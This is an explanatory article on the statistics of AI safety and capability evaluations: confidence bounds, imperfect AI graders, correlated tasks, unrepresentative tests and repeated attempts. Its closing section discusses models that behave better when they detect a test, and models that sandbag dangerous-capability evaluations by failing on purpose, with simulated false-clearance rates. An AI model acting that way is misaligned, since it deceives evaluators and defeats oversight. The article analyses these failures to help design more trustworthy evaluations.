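The best reason for a numerical standard is that developers and outsiders can check it. People can agree on whether an upper bound is below 1% even when they disagree about whether an argument is strong. Anthropic notes that developers may have very different views of what makes a good risk assessment and suggests that third parties should judge the arguments, but those third parties would need a standard too. Under a numerical standard, the developer also has to plan a large enough test beforehand, and a small test can't clear a model by default. Reporting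 the bound takes almost no extra work, since the developer already has the results.

The main objection is that dangerous capability levels are not success rates. Anthropic's threshold for known chemical and biological weapons is whether a model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use them. Nobody can draw a random sample of such attempts. Developers have to use substitutes, such as questions about laboratory work, and a 95% bound on the substitute doesn't measure how well it represents real attempts. A precise number could make a weak argument look rigorous, and developers might prefer the tests that most easily produce such a number.

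The tolerated error level would also be hard to choose. A level of 5% treats wrongly declaring a system safe as only 19 times as bad as wrongly declining to, which seems far too low for a catastrophe, but a much stricter level could require more trials than anyone can run. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety arguments before frontier training continues, but described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". OpenAI expects it to be hard to make them as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability brings new complexity.

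These objections are strong against assigning a single confidence level to the overall conclusion that a model is safe, but much weaker against setting numerical standards for the individual tests behind that conclusion. A developer that cites failed attacks as evidence can report, for example, that 30 independent attempts all failed, that the success rate is therefore at most 9.5% with 95% confidence, and that the same procedure succeeded 27 times out of 30 on a model known to have the capability. Experts would still have to judge what they can infer about the real danger from those attacks, but they would know how much evidence the test provided.

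## Errors that the margin does not cover

The confidence bound rule and the probability rule both allow only for luck in the choice of tasks. Their margins shrink as the test grows, but other errors stay the same size. With 5,000 tasks and a 90% threshold, the margin is 0.7 percentage points. If the grader overlooks one failure in ten, an agent with a true capability of 89% will score about 90.1% on average. This error of 1.1 points is larger than the margin.

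### Imperfect graders

Evaluators often use an AI judge to decide whether an agent succeeded. A judge can miss a real failure or wrongly flag a good answer. Let t be the share of real failures that it flags and u the share of good answers that it flags. If the agent's true failure rate is f, the judge flags a share

u + (t − u)f

of its answers. Suppose a judge flags 70% of failures and never flags a good answer. An agent just below the 90% threshold then appears to fail only 7% of the time. Under the exact rule it passes the 50-task test 13% of the time instead of 3.4%, and it passes a 1,000-task test 96% of the time. A judge that catches every failure but flags 5% of good answers causes the opposite problem. A 98% agent then passes the 50-task test 13% of the time instead of 74%.

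Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, correct for the judge's errors in three steps:

1. People grade a small random sample of the agent's answers, and the judge grades the same answers. Comparing the two sets of grades gives estimates of t and u.
2. The evaluator translates the limit on true failures, f₀, into a limit on flagged answers, f′ = u + (t − u)f₀.
3. The judge grades a much larger sample of N answers. The agent passes if the share it flags is below

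f′ − z √( f′(1 − f′)/N + f₀² t(1 − t)/m₁ + (1 − f₀)² u(1 − u)/m₀ ).

Here m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of failures and good answers in the human-graded sample, and z is again 1.645 for a tolerated error of 5%. The first term under the root is ordinary sampling error, and the other two account for uncertainty in t and u.

Suppose people grade 400 answers and find 20 failures. The judge flags 18 of the failures, so t is 90%, and 19 of the 380 good answers, so u is 5%. A 10% limit on true failures becomes a 13.5% limit on flagged answers. If the judge then grades 10,000 more answers, the cut-off for flagged answers is 11.4%. Only 7% of the variance comes from those 10,000 answers, so having the judge grade another 100,000 would hardly change the cut-off.

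In this example the evaluator would do better without the judge. By the normal approximation, a 95% agent passes about 96% of the time with the judge and about 99% of the time on the 400 human grades alone. Feng and colleagues prove that in large samples the judge reduces false rejections only if

(t − u)² > [ f₀² t(1 − t)/f + (1 − f₀)² u(1 − u)/(1 − f) ] / [ f(1 − f) ].

For the 95% agent, the left side is 0.72 and the right side is 1.23. A judge that catches 90% of failures would be worth using here only if it flagged no more than about 2% of good answers. Good answers far outnumber failures, so even rare false alarms add a lot of noise. The same judge does help when the limit is 25% and the agent fails 15% of the time, because the right side falls to 0.54.

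Feng and colleagues tested the method on small models that detect toxic comments and hate speech, and on the safety of a chatbot's answers. False acceptance stayed within the 5% target. With a good judge, the method rejected far fewer acceptable models than human grades alone, but with a poor judge it could do worse. Prediction-powered inference, which uses the human grades to correct the judge's average directly, usually did better than the method. Neither did as well as a test using the exact values of t and u, which would raise the cut-off in the example above from 11.4% to 12.9%.

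The paper's theorem limits false acceptance to the tolerated error plus extra terms that shrink with the square roots of the sample sizes. The paper calls this a finite-sample guarantee, but the theorem does not give the size of the extra terms. The correction also has the same weakness as the normal approximation when the judge flags none of the good answers in the human sample, because the formula then treats u as exactly zero. Feng and colleagues suggest exact bounds for such cases, and warn against choosing the judge on the same answers used to estimate its errors, because the chosen judge will look better than it is.

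### Tasks that succeed or fail together

The binomial calculations assume that results are independent, but tasks often come in groups, such as several repairs to the same program. An agent that misunderstands the program may fail them all. The effective sample size is the number of independent tasks that would provide as much information. For n tasks in groups of g, with a correlation of ρ between results in the same group, it is

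n / (1 + (g − 1)ρ).

The table applies this to a test of 50 tasks in 10 groups of five. The last column gives the chance that an agent just below 90% gets the 49 successes it needs, if success rates vary between groups according to a Beta distribution.

| Correlation within groups | Effective sample size | False acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 3.4% |
| 0.2 | 28 | 9% |
| 0.5 | 17 | 19% |
| 1 | 10 | 35% |

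A common repair, which Miller recommends, is the clustered standard error. It adds a term for every pair of tasks i and j in the same group:

clustered variance = ordinary variance + (1/n²) × the sum of (yᵢ − ȳ)(yⱼ − ȳ),

where y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, ȳ is the measured score, and the sum counts each pair in both orders. If an agent tends to fail on several tasks in the same group, these products are mostly positive and the variance rises. After a perfect score they are all zero, and so is the standard error.

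Bowyer and colleagues tested this repair on simulated groups of questions, as in a reading test with several questions about each passage. In most of their tests, the correlation within groups was at least 0.5. In small samples, neither the ordinary nor the clustered normal interval contained the true success rate as often as it should. Of the methods they compared, only a Bayesian model with a separate success rate for each group had the right coverage at every sample size. The comparison favoured this model because it assumed the process that generated the data, whereas a real evaluator would have to guess how much the groups vary.

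An evaluator who wants an exact guarantee can draw one task from each group and discard the rest. The drawback is that a 90% threshold then requires at least 29 groups, however many tasks each contains.

Correlation can be even more damaging when the claim concerns very rare failures. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) extends the worst-prior method to an assessor who slightly doubts that the tests are independent. In its model, each test fails with probability x, but a test that follows a failure fails with probability λ. The results are positively correlated if λ is greater than x. The assessor knows neither x nor λ and states only how likely positive correlation seems.

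In one example, software passes 100,000 tests without a failure. If the assessor is sure that the tests are independent, the 99% upper bound on the failure rate is 4.7 in 100,000. If the assessor assigns even a 0.35% prior probability to the tests being positively correlated, the bound rises to 1 in 10.

More failure-free tests can even reduce confidence. Suppose an assessor is 75% sure that the failure rate is at most 1 in 100,000, sees a 1% chance that test results are positively correlated, and wants to show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000. Under the worst prior consistent with these beliefs, confidence is 98% after 50,000 failure-free tests, 79% after 300,000 and below 1% after a million. Even software with a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 would almost certainly fail at least once in a million independent tests. If the tests were perfectly correlated, they would all pass or all fail,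 so a long failure-free record would be as likely as a short one.

An unrealistically long clean record can be a sign that something is wrong with the test. Salako and Zhao mention test cases that are too easy and checking software that misses failures, and they advise the assessor to rule out such causes before relying on more tests. If the software might have no faults at all, confidence levels off instead of collapsing. For an assessor who is 70% sure of perfection and gives positive correlation a 1% chance, confidence can never get above 98.6%. A few early failures can help, because they rule out perfect correlation.

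### Tests that differ from real use

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), the full version of NIST's guide, shows that benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy need different error bars. Suppose an agent always succeeds on 45 of the 50 tasks and always fails on the other five. Its benchmark accuracy is exactly 90%, but the estimate of its generalized accuracy has a standard error of 4.2 percentage points, because another 50 tasks might include three or eight that it cannot do.

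The guide analyses 22 leading language models on three benchmarks. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, NIST reports that some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The guide recommends a mixed model, which estimates the difficulty of each question along with the ability of each model. This gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than averaging the scores, but it requires more assumptions. The estimates also showed that the question writers' difficulty labels poorly predicted which questions were hard for the models. An evaluator who uses such labels to make a test representative may therefore choose the wrong mix of easy and hard questions.

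These intervals do not cover the error that arises when the population differs from the benchmark, and a developer who chooses the tasks has a reason to choose easier ones. deVadoss (2026), in *Conformance as a Distribution*, simulates this for a certificate stating that a system's failure rate is at most 5%. The auditor runs 400 tests and tolerates a 2.5% chance of false certification, so a system passes with at most 11 failures. The system's tasks fall into eight kinds, with failure rates between 1% and 12%, and the developer tells the auditor how common each kind is. In simulated cases where the true failure rate was above 5%, honest reports led to false certification 0.2% of the time. When developers shifted the reported mixture as far as they could towards tasks that the system did well, the rate rose to 45.7%.

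deVadoss proposes comparing the declared mixture with logs of real use and fining the developer according to the mismatch. With a penalty weight ten times the value of the certificate, false certification fell back to 0.2%. The auditor needs access to the logs for this, and the system must already be in use.

The evaluator can also widen the margin to allow for a mismatch of known size. Suppose up to 10% of the test would have to change to match real use, and the agent's success rate is between 60% and 100% on every kind of task. The test can then overstate the agent's capability by at most 10% of that 40-point range, or 4 points, according to a bound that deVadoss proves. The evaluator should therefore require a lower confidence bound of 94% instead of 90%, which only a perfect score would meet on a 50-task test.

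A test can also be unrepresentative because the agent has seen some of the tasks in training. An agent that solves just under 90% of unseen tasks has a 3.4% chance of being falsely accepted if none of the 50 test tasks have leaked. If 10 have leaked and the agent always solves them, that chance rises to 8%, and if 25 have leaked, it rises to 27%. Evaluators can prevent this by keeping the tasks secret. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reports that NIST began such a scheme in July 2026, with datasets that model developers cannot see.

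Even a representative test can miss a serious weakness in a small part of a system's use. deVadoss considers a system that fails 15% of the time for a group that makes up 1% of its use, and 2% of the time for everyone else. Its overall failure rate is 2.1%, and with 400 tests it has an 85% chance of earning the 5% certificate. The certificate is correct about the average, but the small group faces three times the permitted failure rate. An auditor who wanted an 80% chance of certifying an acceptable system for this group would need 312 tests from the group. If the auditor can identify the group's tasks beforehand, those 312 tests are enough, but if the tests follow the mixture of real use, it would take about 31,200 to include that many from the group.

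### Claims about every task

*Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, 2026) works out when a limited test can support claims that cover many settings at once or every possible input.

If an evaluator wants to estimate a system's success rate in each of m unrelated settings to within a distance ε, the number of tests must grow in proportion to m/ε². Results from one setting reveal nothing about the others, so covering 1,000 settings takes at least about 100 times as many tests as covering 10. If the settings share many of the same tasks, the evaluator can draw from a common pool and reweight the results for each setting. The number of tests is then at most proportional to

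(1 + V) ln(m/δ) / ε²,

where δ is the permitted chance of error and V measures how badly the best common pool fits the worst-fitting setting. If each setting uses a different half of the same pool, V is at most 1. With a δ of 5%, going from 10 settings to 1,000 then less than doubles this bound.

A claim that a system almost never fails on any input is much harder to certify. Suppose there are 2ⁿ possible inputs and the evaluator wants to know the number of failing inputs to within M. Wu and colleagues prove that no method can do this reliably with T tests if

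T(2M + 1) ≤ 2ⁿ / 4.

The argument goes as follows:

1. Nature tosses a coin. On heads the system is perfect, and on tails it fails on a block of 2M + 1 consecutive inputs at a random position.
2. T tests hit the block with a probability of at most T(2M + 1)/2ⁿ, which is at most one quarter. At least three-quarters of the time, the evaluator would therefore see only successes in either case.
3. After a clean record, any estimate of the number of failures is wrong by more than M in at least one of the two cases. The evaluator is therefore wrong at least half the time after a clean record, and at least three-eighths of the time overall.

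For example, there are 2⁴⁰ ordered pairs of 20-bit numbers (numbers up to about a million). By this argument, 270 million tests are too few to reliably distinguish a perfect adder from one that fails on a block of 1,001 pairs. The faulty adder can be simple, since two comparisons can check whether an input lies in the block.

This result does not undermine a 90% threshold. The block contains less than one input in a billion, and 299 clean random tests still show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 1%. To conclude that the system can add, however, the evaluator also needs to know something about how it can fail. Wu and colleagues give the example of parity functions, which compute whether a chosen set of bits contains an odd number of ones. Any wrong parity function disagrees with the right one on exactly half of all inputs. If the system is known to compute some parity function,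 ten random tests will miss a wrong one only about once in 1,000 times.

### Repeated attempts and picking the best

A tolerated error of 5% applies to a single test. If a system exactly at the threshold takes 24 independent tests and has a 5% chance of passing each, it has about a 71% chance of passing at least one. With the 50-task exact rule, the actual error is 3.4% per test, but the chance of passing at least one is still 56%.

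Testing several versions and submitting the best has a similar effect. If a developer tries 10 versions, each with a true success rate just below 90%, there is a 29% chance that at least one passes the 50-task test. In their 2023 study of simulated robots, Vincent and colleagues show that a bound on the best of several candidates needs a correction for the number tried, and point out that some earlier work on choosing robot controllers omitted this correction. The evaluator can divide the tolerated error by the number of candidates, or choose a winner on one set of tasks and certify it on another, as long as the second set is used only once.

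Dividing 5% equally among 24 attempts leaves 0.2% for each. With a 90% threshold, the shortest test that an agent can pass then grows from 29 tasks to 59. The evaluator also has to know the number of attempts beforehand, which is difficult for a system that needs a new certificate after every major update. deVadoss compares three ways to set the tolerated error when the number is unknown:

- Halving starts at 2.5% and halves the tolerated error at each attempt, so the total never exceeds 5%.
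- A fixed reset uses 5% every time.
- Alpha-investing treats the tolerated error as money in an account. Each test risks some of the balance, and each certification adds to it.

The simulation put a system through certification 24 times, with 400 tests each time and a 5% limit on the failure rate. On each attempt, the system had a 70% chance of being acceptable, with a failure rate of 2%. Otherwise its failure rate was exactly at the limit, which deVadoss counts as unacceptable.

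| Schedule | At least one false certification | Approximate false share of certificates | Acceptable systems certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halving | 1.0% | 0.3% | 21% |
| Fixed reset | 23.1% | 1.6% | 94% |
| Alpha-investing | 33.8% | 2.7% | 92% |

Halving is safe but soon becomes too strict, certifying almost nothing after the fifteenth attempt. deVadoss favours alpha-investing over the fixed reset because it limits the share of false certificates. Yet in this simulation the fixed reset did better on all three measures. Most candidates were good, so the alpha-investing account kept growing and later tests became more lenient.

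Alpha-investing is more useful when most candidates are bad. If all 24 were at the limit, the fixed reset would lead to about 0.9 false certificates on average, while alpha-investing is guaranteed to keep the average to about 0.05. This is a reason to prefer alpha-investing when the regulator does not know how good the candidates will be. Under any of these schedules, a company could get a new allowance by presenting one product as several. deVadoss suggests giving each company a single allowance to divide as it chooses.

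### Systems that behave differently when tested

All the calculations so far assume that a system behaves the same way in a test as in use. deVadoss cites research in which language models changed their behaviour when they inferred that they were being evaluated, and simulates how this would affect a certificate. The simulated system fails 6% of the time in use, just above the 5% limit, but fails 60% less often when it detects a test.

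If the system cannot distinguish tests from real use, 400 tests falsely certify it 0.2% of the time. The rate rises to 8.7% if it recognises half of the tests and 74.3% if it recognises all of them. A system that fails 8% of the time in use and recognises every test is certified 37% of the time. The simulation did not use a language model, and deVadoss chose the 60% improvement, so the figures show how large the problem could be but don't measure how common it is.

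A larger test makes this error worse. The system that recognises every test fails 2.4% of the time while being tested, so more tests would only confirm that its failure rate during testing is below 5%.

The same problem affects tests for dangerous capabilities, where a system could hide what it can do by failing on purpose. In the earlier example, a model counts as dangerous if it succeeds on at least 20% of attack tasks. A model that could succeed on 40% of the tasks but tried on only a quarter of them would score about 10%. With 50 tasks, the upper-bound rule would clear this model 62% of the time, but less than 0.1% of the time if it always tried.

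deVadoss's repair is to take the test from real use. Before the system starts work, an auditor randomly chooses which requests to check and publishes the choice in a sealed form that nobody can read or alter until the auditor opens it. The system has no way of knowing which requests count, so its failure rate on them is the same as on the rest. The auditor must be able to grade the chosen requests afterwards, without the system noticing and without the developer influencing the grades.

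This method requires real requests, so an evaluator cannot use it to decide whether to release a system in the first place. It suits a limited release in which failures do little harm and people can correct them. It is of little use for a capability such as helping to build a weapon, because the evaluator needs an answer before anyone makes a real request.
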